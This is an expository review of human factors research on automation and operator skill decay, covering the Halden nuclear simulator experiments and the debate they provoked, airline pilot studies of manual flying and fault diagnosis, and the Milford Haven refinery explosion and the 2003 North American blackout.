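In a 2009 experiment at Halden, software took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power and did the basic monitoring, while operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, so any tendency of high automation to put people out of the loop should have appeared here. The researchers searched the data for unusually poor performance or awareness, and used video, simulator logs and interviews. During each run, a process expert also pressed a button when the crew seemed to be out of the loop. This filtering left 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, compared with 127 cases in which the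 operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts analysed the 17 events, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same crews at different levels of automation would be. The experiment varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, but automation was high throughout. A search for outliers can also miss a slowdown that affects every crew equally, because no crew would stand out.

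For a 1998 Halden experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classed them by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classes from records of how many controllers, protection systems and automatic programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had replaced them with manual control. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. The degree of automation in a student experiment is a setting on one aid, but a plant has many automatic devices that each do more or less from minute to minute, and it isn't obvious what an engineer would measure to determine the overall degree of automation.

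The remaining two experiments, both from 2002, did compare degrees of automation. They tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a written procedure and can do part of the work for them. At a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures.

The EDF experiment was a poor test of automation, though its result looks favorable. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, although a summary elsewhere in the same presentation calls them licensed. They worked alone instead of in crews and were free to ignore the software, and people who do not use automation can hardly fall out of the loop because of it. The published test statistic would fit a design with only six participants.

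### A valve that would not close

The second 2002 experiment, run at Halden with licensed crews, has been the most debated. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, presented it as a test of the lumberjack effect, although it was not designed as one. Eight crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

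Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves behind them closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to realise that they could close a separate block valve instead. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events triggered the relief system again, and each time the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast.

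Crews with more automation did not respond more slowly or perform worse, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness scores rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators said that the software was harder to work with at higher degrees of automation, and that they felt more out of the loop.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation). They welcomed a realistic test with professionals but raised five objections to this one.

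The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but in this experiment a valve failed while the procedure software worked correctly. Wickens and colleagues thought that software which helps crews manage faults, and does not itself fail, might well improve their response. Their point is fair but limited, because the software did stop and the crew had to take over from it. In a real plant, a broken component is probably a common reason for automation to stop. The experiment did not test automation that keeps running but misleads the crew, for instance by recommending the wrong step or marking a valve as closed when it is open.

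**The measure of situation awareness was doubtful.** After each scenario, operators rated how important process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often their ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspected that the questions partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so operators were keeping track of it. They added that no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough in process control.

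Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument. Takeover readiness depends on knowing the state of the plant when the failure occurs, and a crew answering a questionnaire at the end has had the whole scenario to work it out. The rise in awareness should therefore be treated as weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. A laboratory study has also found such a rise, though. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, received a positive score of 0.60 for awareness in the meta-analysis.

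The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of playing down the data that did not suit them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the effect does not predict how people feel, and that operators might have disliked the software because it was new to them. Both sides could be right, because people can find a job harder and still do it equally well by putting in more effort. Experienced crews might do this for an hour in a simulator while researchers watch. The ratings do not show that takeovers got worse, but a plant manager would be unwise to ignore them.

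The experiments used too few crews to detect short delays reliably. If researchers compare two conditions across eight crews in the usual way, they have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of each crew's difference between the conditions. If that standard deviation were two minutes, the experiment would usually detect an average delay of 2.4 minutes but miss a delay of one minute, even though one minute can determine whether the time margin is positive.

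Jamieson and Skraaning responded to this objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised the statistical power to 0.94. Degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is harder to exclude, because power is calculated for an assumed effect size and extra scenarios do not fully replace extra crews if crews differ in how they react to automation. A range for the possible delay in seconds would be more useful here than a p-value.

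The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it cannot show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. This gap matters for testing the lumberjack effect as a whole, but much less for testing only whether automation makes takeovers worse.

An objection raised in 2024 may be more damaging than most of the original five. Every scenario contained a stuck relief valve, so crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews found it late, and others never did. But randomising only spreads the lack of surprise evenly across the conditions. At work, operators usually do not expect a serious failure on the day it happens. Counting only each crew's first scenario would leave about two crews per condition, far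 too few to compare.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction, so they count its absence in realistic experiments heavily against it. Its defenders say that more automation makes bad takeovers more likely but not certain, and that the likelihood also depends on competing tasks, training and whether displays show what the automation is doing. They also point to accidents. By one count, 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents involved people who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. Like Strauch's cases, though, these events cannot show whether the crews would have done better with less automation. If the effect depends on so many conditions, researchers need to state them before designers can use it to plan a control room.

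### What counts as an automation failure?

The first objection, about the valve, led to a separate debate. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined failure either so narrowly or so broadly that it was unclear what each experiment tested. They proposed three main types of failure.

In an elementary failure, the automation loses a function, for example because of a power cut or a programming error. A systemic failure arises from the way the parts work together. A faulty sensor can feed wrong data to a working controller, or automation can keep compensating for a broken component and hide the damage, as the autopilot did in the Boeing 747 that lost an engine. The third type is a breakdown between people and automation, for example when the automation enters a mode that the operator cannot see. Skraaning and Jamieson put slips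 and misunderstandings by people and organisations, such as accidentally switching off the automation, in a separate group.

Under this scheme, the Halden valve counts as a systemic failure and the experiment becomes a legitimate test. This classification suits the experimenters, but the distinction also matters to operators. When automation loses power, the operator knows at once. When a sensor is wrong, everything may look normal, so the operator first has to realise that a takeover is needed. An elementary failure with a clear alarm takes almost no time to notice, while a systemic one can use up most of the available time before diagnosis begins.

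Fifteen commentaries followed. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered another classification and argued that operators regard any loss of the automation's help as a failure, whatever its cause. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought the field should focus less on types of failure and more on whether the interface makes the automation's state clear, both when it fails and when it works as designed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as people draw the system's boundaries wider, and worried that the labels could lead people to blame operators.

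The boundaries between the types are blurry. Strauch wrote that the autothrottle malfunctioned in the 2009 Amsterdam crash. In the 2024 debate, the same crash served as an example both of automation working as intended outside the conditions it was designed for and of a hidden mode. An experimenter recreating the event would build a different scenario from each description.

Most usefully, Kanaan and Donmez used the scheme to classify 93 studies of automated driving. Of these, 82 used hidden or unexpected modes, 22 used takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two used systemic failures (some studies fell into more than one category). Driving is very different from process control, but the count supports the suspicion that experimenters keep testing the few failures that are easy to stage. None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual choice of failures as realistic.

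Experimenters also tend to stage several failures at random times in one session. People are often poor at detecting the first failure and better at detecting later ones, so an average over all of them probably overstates operators' readiness. But random timing also prevents experienced operators from relying on their knowledge of when automation is likely to fail. An operator who expects trouble during a feed change can watch more closely for that hour. Most experiments have no such pattern to learn, so they may understate how well professionals perform at work.

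### Rail signallers, seafarers and turbine operators

There is little evidence from other control rooms, and much of it has the same gap as the Halden experiment. Balfe and colleagues (2015) compared three degrees of automation in rail signalling. The signaller controlled the movement of every train at the lowest degree, trains followed preset paths at the middle one, and software set the routes from the timetable at the highest. Signallers reported less workload with more automation, both in normal running and during disruption. Performance varied least between signallers at the highest degree.

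Those results favour automation, but the disruption affected the trains, and the signallers still had working software to help them. Had the software stopped at the same moment, the signallers used to the highest degree of automation would have had the most work to take over. Balfe and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence about how automation helps operators during a disruption, but poor evidence about takeovers. They also suggest that much of the benefit was already present at the middle degree of automation, which matters to anyone who wants to keep operators involved.

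Two maritime simulator studies, with 50 and 60 participants, found that seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in automation. This counts against the idea that professional experience solves the problem. The findings do not show whether a higher degree of automation makes the problem worse, because that would require a comparison with crews who had less automation.

Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, studied operators at two Swedish nuclear plants whose turbines can be started manually, step by step or fully automatically. He separated problems caused by the degree of automation from problems caused by a poor interface. Most experiments don't separate the two. If a highly automated system also gives its operators less information, a better display alone might fix a slow takeover.

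Skraaning and Jamieson wrote in 2024 that researchers at Halden had begun testing how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. The researchers wanted to establish that such failures cause trouble for crews in a realistic simulator before looking for remedies. That order is sensible because much of the earlier argument concerned an experiment designed for something else.

### What a decisive test would need

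People with little training, working on simple tasks, tend to take over worse when automation has been doing more of the work. They also miss failures of steady automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Several groups have found this with different equipment, and nobody in the debate seriously disputes it. No study has yet shown or ruled out the same pattern among licensed operators in a realistic control room. The best single experiment could not have ruled it out, because it had only eight crews and used a recurring valve.

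A better experiment would let crews work with the automation for weeks, not just one training session, so that they come to trust it. Some crews would have a high degree of automation and others a low one, with equally good displays. Each crew would then face one failure without warning. The automation would stop and sound an alarm for some crews and carry on with a false reading for others, because these failures differ greatly in how hard they are to notice. The researchers would record how long each crew took to notice, diagnose and act, and compare the total with the time available before harm. They would also check what the crew knew about the state of the plant when the failure began. Both camps would agree before the experiment on how many seconds of delay would matter.

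The obstacle is finding enough crews. If each crew can be surprised only once, researchers cannot reuse it in every condition as they did at Halden. To have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two groups (0.8 standard deviations), they would need about 26 crews in each group. For a medium difference (0.5), they would need about 64 in each, or 128 crews to study a single kind of failure, which is more than any one plant has. But crews already train regularly in full-scope simulators. If several companies included the same unannounced failure in those sessions and pooled the results, they could reach these numbers within a few years.

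Even that would test only people fresh from training. To find out how much skill decay adds to the difficulty of taking over, the researchers would have to include crews who had gone different lengths of time without practising the task, and let some of them study the plant's state first.

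## Tests of working airline pilots

Researchers have tested far more airline pilots than control-room crews because pilots already attend the regular simulator sessions that a study of skill decay needs. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) describes US and European rules that require a proficiency check every year, and a researcher can add half an hour to the end of one. Pilots everywhere fly the same basic manoeuvres to published limits, so researchers can compare them on a common scale. Pilots also log their flights, so a researcher can find out how many landings each one made last month.

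Researchers usually test each pilot only once and have no score from ten years earlier for comparison, so a poor result may mean that the pilot has lost the skill or never had it.

### Removing the automation in steps

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a navigation computer. Each pilot spent about five hours on the experiment at NASA's simulator, flying into Memphis, which most of them did not know. The copilot worked for the researchers and did routine jobs on request, but never pointed out mistakes.

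With full automation, the autopilot and autothrottle flew a programmed route. In the second condition, pilots steered by hand with the autothrottle and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the third, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course to exceed the course indicator's scale. The table shows the percentage of assignments with an error. A missed approach is the climb away from the runway when a pilot cannot land.

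| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Arrival: speed | 8 | 23 | 15 |
| Arrival: altitude | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Approach: runway centre line | not tested | 0 | 6 |
| Approach: descent path | not tested | 0 | 13 |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0 | 6 |
| Missed approach: course | not tested | 6 | 13 |
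| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 6 | 38 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not tested | 0 | 6 |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Given how few practised this way, the pilots did well on the approach, and the few who left the correct path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact.

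The speed errors in the missed approach are a substantial exception. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and 2 with it. (The paper's text reverses this difference, apparently by mistake, since its table lists the 12 errors under the condition without the flight director.) During a missed approach, thrust, pitch and configuration all change within a few busy minutes. An emergency takeover is probably more like a missed approach than a quiet arrival.

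### Keeping track and finding faults

Casner and colleagues also took away the navigation computer and its map. The pilots had to fly from one radio beacon to the next and work out their position from charts, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. They remembered how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. But seven misplaced the point at which to begin the missed approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

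This mental picture is a large part of situation awareness. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner called building and updating it "flat-out intellectual work" and said the more worrying problems appeared there.

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the crew. These were silent faults of the type Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic. The table shows the percentage of pilots who took each step.

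| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100 | 69 | 81 | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 94 | 63 | 56 | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100 | 94 | 94 | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not then check the working instrument on the other side of the cockpit. All five who failed to cross-check the altimeter strayed from their altitude.

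The airspeed fault resembles the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed it, but 15 also flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. When the warning first sounded, 14 lowered the nose and only five added thrust. Half of the pilots solved the problem after one or two warnings, and the others set off 4 to 13 each. The pilots noticed the problem in time but used up their time margin while working out the answer. They would still have scored nearly full marks on a test that recorded only whether they diagnosed the fault.

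About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills as long as they follow what the automation is doing.

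That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind-wandering in the simulator may also have made pilots perform worse that day. In that case, the experiment measured poor attention or the out-of-the-loop problem rather than years of skill decay.

It also lacked a comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every day, so the error rates cannot show that navigation had faded more than hand control. Navigation may have been the harder task to begin with. Older evidence makes the interpretation more convincing. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and then stopped them from flying for four months. Well-learned control skills held up surprisingly well, while recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations got significantly worse.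 Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis found a difference in the same direction, although on very different tasks.

### Landings in the past month

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, looked for the effect of practice more directly. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline just after their annual check, and published the main results with colleagues in 2010. With one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, the pilots flew an approach through cloud in a crosswind, failed to see the runway and had to climb away.

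An examiner rated 22% of the pilots tolerable but weak, meaning not necessarily dangerous but not an example for others to follow. None of them had failed the check. They had just spent hours in the simulator, so they may have performed better than they usually would.

The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. The relationship was clearest for airspeed, which pilots held steadier if they had flown more of these approaches (a correlation of −0.44 with speed variation, after Ebbatson allowed for total hours). This accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation. Recent practice did not reliably predict how closely they followed the runway centre line or the descent path.

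Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than a career spent on older, less automated aircraft, but his evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks. He lists 12 significant links between recent practice and the flight measurements, and six for career experience. But the p-values show that he used one-sided tests for recent practice and two-sided tests for career experience. With two-sided tests for both, only about five of the 12 links would remain significant. The airspeed result would easily remain significant, and career experience was significantly linked only to how the pilots moved the controls, not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

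The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may switch it off more often.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided much of this problem by comparing fleets. They tested 126 pilots whom one European airline had selected at random. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and averaged about 16 landings in the previous 30 days. The long-haul pilots flew the larger A340 and averaged two to four, mainly because their flights are longer. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots flew the rest of the approach by hand in gusty wind under low cloud.

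The fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, indicates how large the difference was. Landing instruments show deviations in dots, and the licence limit is one dot. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off the runway centre line, depending on how they corrected errors, and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. The long-haul pilots' deviations were roughly twice as large but, on average, still well within the limit.

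Age is unlikely to explain the difference between the fleets. The long-haul first officers averaged 36 years old and the short-haul captains 43, so the less practised pilots were not always older. Aircraft type is harder to rule out. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, but the A340 is several times heavier, and no pilot flew both. Haslbeck and Hoermann would have needed some long-haul pilots with many recent landings to separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft type.

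Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many pilots would fail. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, apparently at the same airline. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed outside the licence limits at some point. With so few failures, this gap could still be due to chance (p is about 0.07 in an exact test), although the difference in average accuracy was far too large to be. Most of the captains, who made about three landings a month, still met the standard.

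The fleet comparison reflects differences in practice more than in automation, since a long-haul pilot would make few landings even in an aircraft without an autopilot. *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006) examined automation use more directly. An instructor rated 110 airline, corporate and military pilots in a training device with old-fashioned round dials. Those more inclined to use automated modes scanned the instruments less effectively and had weaker manual skills. As with Ebbatson's pilots, though, they may have preferred automation because they were weaker at flying by hand.

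### Do the results conflict?

Casner and colleagues called manual control largely intact, while Ebbatson and the German researchers warned that it erodes. Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Casner's group at NASA recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. It would have recorded no error for a long-haul pilot who drifted 0.28 dots from the centre line, which the Munich group would have counted as clearly reduced precision.

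Casner's study also had little chance of detecting an effect of practice, because all 16 pilots flew the same long-haul type and only two practised without the flight director. The lack of a significant link between practice and performance is therefore weak evidence that no link exists.

The studies largely agree on airspeed. It was the measure most clearly tied to recent practice in Ebbatson's test, and the one that worsened most in Casner's missed approach. These results suggest that hand-flying loses precision first, and that large errors stay uncommon until the pilot gets busy. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) is harder to reconcile with this. Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, Gillen's pilots also rated themselves more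 highly than their flying justified, so pilots may be poor judges of when they need practice.

Neither Ebbatson nor Haslbeck and Hoermann scored navigation or fault-finding separately, so the finding that working pilots are weaker in mental skills depends mostly on Casner's 16 volunteers. It is probably right, but it needs to be tested with more pilots.

None of these researchers measured how fast an individual pilot's skill declines, because they did not retest the same people after a gap. A more recent paper by Leonidov bases a training schedule on a decline of about 30% in mental skills over four months without practice, and credits the figure to Casner and colleagues. They reported no such decline and imposed no four-month gap, which comes from the 1971 experiment. Leonidov's paper contains no new tests of pilots, so the figure is not a recent measurement.

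### Emergencies that pilots had rehearsed

Pilots who practise a skill regularly can still fail to use it in an emergency they don't expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they rehearsed regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. Airlines tend to stage these the same way each time, and pilots know in advance what is coming. The researchers presented each emergency once in the familiar way and once when the pilots had no particular reason to expect it.

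In the familiar version of the event, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots still had the skill, since they had shown it in the same simulator. In the routine sessions, however, they had not practised recognising the event and deciding which response it called for.

If announcing an emergency in advance can hide the difference between good and poor responses in experienced pilots, repeating an emergency, like the stuck relief valve at Halden, may also hide it in nuclear crews.

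The 2013 experiment also helps explain why, in the 2014 study, the seven of Casner's 16 pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspected that the airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and little else. An annual check is therefore good evidence that a pilot can carry out a response, but much poorer evidence of takeover readiness. Other researchers have tested whether training with surprises does better.

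### Modes that change by themselves

In all of these tests, the automation was off or the instruments were wrong. Pilots also get into trouble when everything works as designed. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as climb at a fixed rate or hold an altitude. Modern airliners have separate modes for steering, climbing and thrust, and the automation can change some of them without a command from the pilot.

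Suppose a pilot sets a target of 10,000 feet and tells the autopilot to climb at a fixed rate. Shortly before 10,000 feet, the autopilot switches itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off gently, and then to one that holds the altitude. The main sign of either change is a short label on the display. If air traffic control assigns a new altitude during the levelling-off and the pilot dials it in, the autopilot on some aircraft cancels the levelling-off and returns to a plain climb, which may no longer stop at the altitude the pilot has in mind. Each step follows the designer's rules, but a pilot who missed one label will be surprised by what the aircraft does next.

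The psychologist Nadine Sarter and the engineer David Woods made the best-known studies of such automation surprises, several of which appear in Sarter and Woods (1993), *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They first collected pilots' accounts of problems with the flight management system and observed pilots learning to use it. They then gave 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with tasks designed to test their knowledge of the system.

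The pilots handled routine tasks well. In unusual situations with little time, they showed gaps in their understanding of when a mode becomes available, what makes it switch and what the aircraft will do afterwards. One task was to abandon a takeoff at low speed. Most of the pilots did not disconnect the autothrottle, which was still active and could push the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulled them back.

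Many of them had probably never learned the rule, since ordinary flights give a pilot no reason to. More hand-flying would not have helped, because they did not lack skill at the controls. In a later simulation on the more automated A320, Sarter and Woods still found surprises, but the typical problem was now that pilots failed to step in, or stepped in late, when the aircraft did something undesirable that they had not asked for.

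These experiments show which misunderstandings are possible, but the researchers chose situations to bring them out, so the failure rates don't measure how often they happen in normal flying. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for a 2017 paper and estimated about three automation surprises per pilot per year, or one every 200 hours for someone who flies 600 hours a year. Fewer than a tenth of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state. Pilots can only report surprises they noticed and remembered, so the true number is probably higher, though the missing ones may be mostly trivial.

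Other surveys cover habits and opinions. In one that Hemant Bhana conducted at a US airline and described in AeroSafety World (2010), 276 pilots reported how often they confirmed that the navigation mode had engaged. About 62% said they did so 86 to 100% of the time, the highest band, but 12% said 60% or less. That is a sizeable minority for such a basic check, and the true share may be higher because people seldom understate their own diligence.

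AINonline's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports on a European regulator's survey of 151 people. In the survey, 72% agreed that regaining control is difficult when the automation reaches its limits and disconnects, and 80% thought that basic flying skills decline without practice. These answers show that the worry is common among pilots, but Gillen's results are a reason not to treat pilots' opinions as measurements of skill.

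### From the cockpit to the control room

The hand-flying results apply least to control rooms. A pilot on approach corrects the flight path every few seconds, and a small loss of smoothness shows up at once. Few control-room tasks need such frequent correction or reveal errors so quickly. A refinery operator who takes manual control of a column may wait many minutes to see the effect of one adjustment, and a nuclear operator spends much of a takeover working through written procedures.

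Finding a fault that triggers no alarm is much closer to control-room work. Experienced pilots often did not compare a doubtful altimeter with the one across the cockpit, which is the same kind of step as checking a suspicious temperature against a second sensor. Plant operators usually have more time, however. A three-minute delay in diagnosis can cause an aircraft to crash on approach but may do no harm in a plant with a 30-minute margin.

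Pilots fly in pairs and control room operators also have colleagues, but Casner's group told the copilot to stay silent about mistakes. A real copilot would have caught some of the missed descents. The individual error rates in that experiment therefore overstate how often a crew would err, in an aircraft or in a control room, by an amount that nobody measured.

Pilots probably get more relevant practice than plant operators. Even a long-haul captain lands a few times a month, and every landing uses much of the skill that a manual approach requires. A plant operator may go years between start-ups and never meet a particular fault outside a simulator. Plant faults also vary more, so practice on one may help little with the next. If two to four landings a month are too few to keep a long-haul pilot as precise as a short-haul colleague, it is hard to be confident that operators stay proficient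 at tasks they do by hand far less often. But a pilot's precision in following a landing beam is a poor guide to how much skill an operator would lose. To measure that loss, plants would first need a record of how often each operator has done the task by hand and an agreed way to score it, both of which airlines already have.

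## Accident and blackout investigations

Accident investigators study real takeovers that operators did not expect. In a simulator, by contrast, pilots know that nobody will die, and control-room crews usually expect something to break. Investigators can often reconstruct events to the second from flight recorders, control-system logs and phone recordings. Some of their cases come from control rooms, where experimenters have tested very few crews.

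This section covers five events. For each, it describes what the automation was doing, how long people had to respond, whether they lacked skill, awareness, correct information or time, and whether more practice would have changed the outcome. Four of the events ended in disaster, and in the other a crew safely landed a badly damaged airliner.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its full investigation in 1997. A thunderstorm had started a fire on one unit and disturbed several others. Operators shut down most of the units but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

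| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | The storm interrupts the flow through the cracking unit's columns. As the level in the debutaniser falls, the control system shuts its outlet valve. |
| After the flow returns | The valve stays shut, but the control room's display shows it as open. |
| Over the following hours | The column overfills, and liquid escapes through the relief system into a drum that protects the flare. |
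| Last 11 minutes | Two operators receive 275 alarms. |
| 13:23 | About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, released when a pipe at the overfilled drum broke, explode. |

At Milford Haven, liquid was flowing into the debutaniser, the type of column that Henry's students learned to run, and almost none was coming out. An operator could have discovered this by comparing the two flows. But the display showed a false valve position, and HSE's short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. The operators would have had to collect the figures from separate screens during a plant-wide disturbance.

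The alarms made this harder. In the last 11 minutes, a new one arrived every 2.4 seconds on average. The full investigation found that 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms had high priority, although many were only informational, so the operators could not use the priorities to find the few that mattered.

The operators had about five hours between the storm and the explosion, but without correct information about the valve they did not understand the state of the column. More practice controlling a healthy column by hand would probably not have helped much, because even a skilled operator who believes a false reading will correct the wrong problem. Practice in tracing a disturbance through several units might have helped, and so might practice in deciding when to shut down. HSE criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and recommended clear guidance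 and training on that decision. It did not attribute the explosion to skill decay.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It started in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. The US and Canadian governments set up a joint task force, which published its final report in April 2004.

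FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that gave them visual and audible signals of events on their part of the grid (IT World Canada). Early that afternoon the program stopped working without alerting them, which The Register (2004) called a silent failure. An operator who hears no alarms on an ordinary day can reasonably assume that no lines have tripped, and these operators continued to assume this for almost an hour and a half.

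| Time (Eastern) | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:13 | Voltage is low | An operator asks for more voltage support |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland trips | The operators know about it |
| 14:14 | | The alarm program fails without warning |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that tripped briefly, but the operators have had no alarm |
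| 14:54 | | The backup computer has now failed too, and screens refresh slowly |
| 15:05 | The first major line sags into a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The second major line trips | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The third major line trips | No alarm |
| 15:42 | Smaller lines are overloading | An operator tells computer staff that the system seems seriously wrong |
| 16:05:57 | A further major line trips, and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio | |
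| 16:13 | The cascade is over | |

The operators were attentive to some problems. The 13:13 entry, from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, describes someone who had noticed weak voltage and was trying to correct it. After 14:14, however, the operators lost track of which lines were still in service.

Other people had some of the information the operators lacked. Three days after the blackout, Shepard (2003) reported in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* that coordinators at the regional grid organisation had spoken with FirstEnergy at least three times as the problems grew. But the regional organisation's own software for calculating the state of the grid was out of action for most of the afternoon. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed, and they restarted one at 15:08, but they did not ask the operators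 whether the alarms had come back.

When the neighbouring utility phoned about the tripped line, the operators trusted their alarm system, which had stayed silent, over the caller and did not investigate the discrepancy. This looks a lot like automation complacency. An operator used to alarms failing might have checked the screen for that line.

The operators had 60 minutes between the first tree contact and the loss of the line that began the wider cascade. When an operator said that something was wrong with the computers, 24 minutes were left. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have stopped the blackout from spreading. The Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* highlighted this finding and the judgement that FirstEnergy "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition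 of its system".

A crew with a rehearsed plan can disconnect customers within twenty-four minutes. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this in the area, and its operators did not try to do it by hand. The task force found that some operators in the region had not been adequately trained to recognise and respond to emergencies, and singled out the lack of realistic simulations and drills. Better-practised operators would therefore have had a real chance of realising that the alarms had failed and then acting in time. Many of the operators had never rehearsed for such a rare emergency, so the finding concerns missing training and is not evidence of skill decay.

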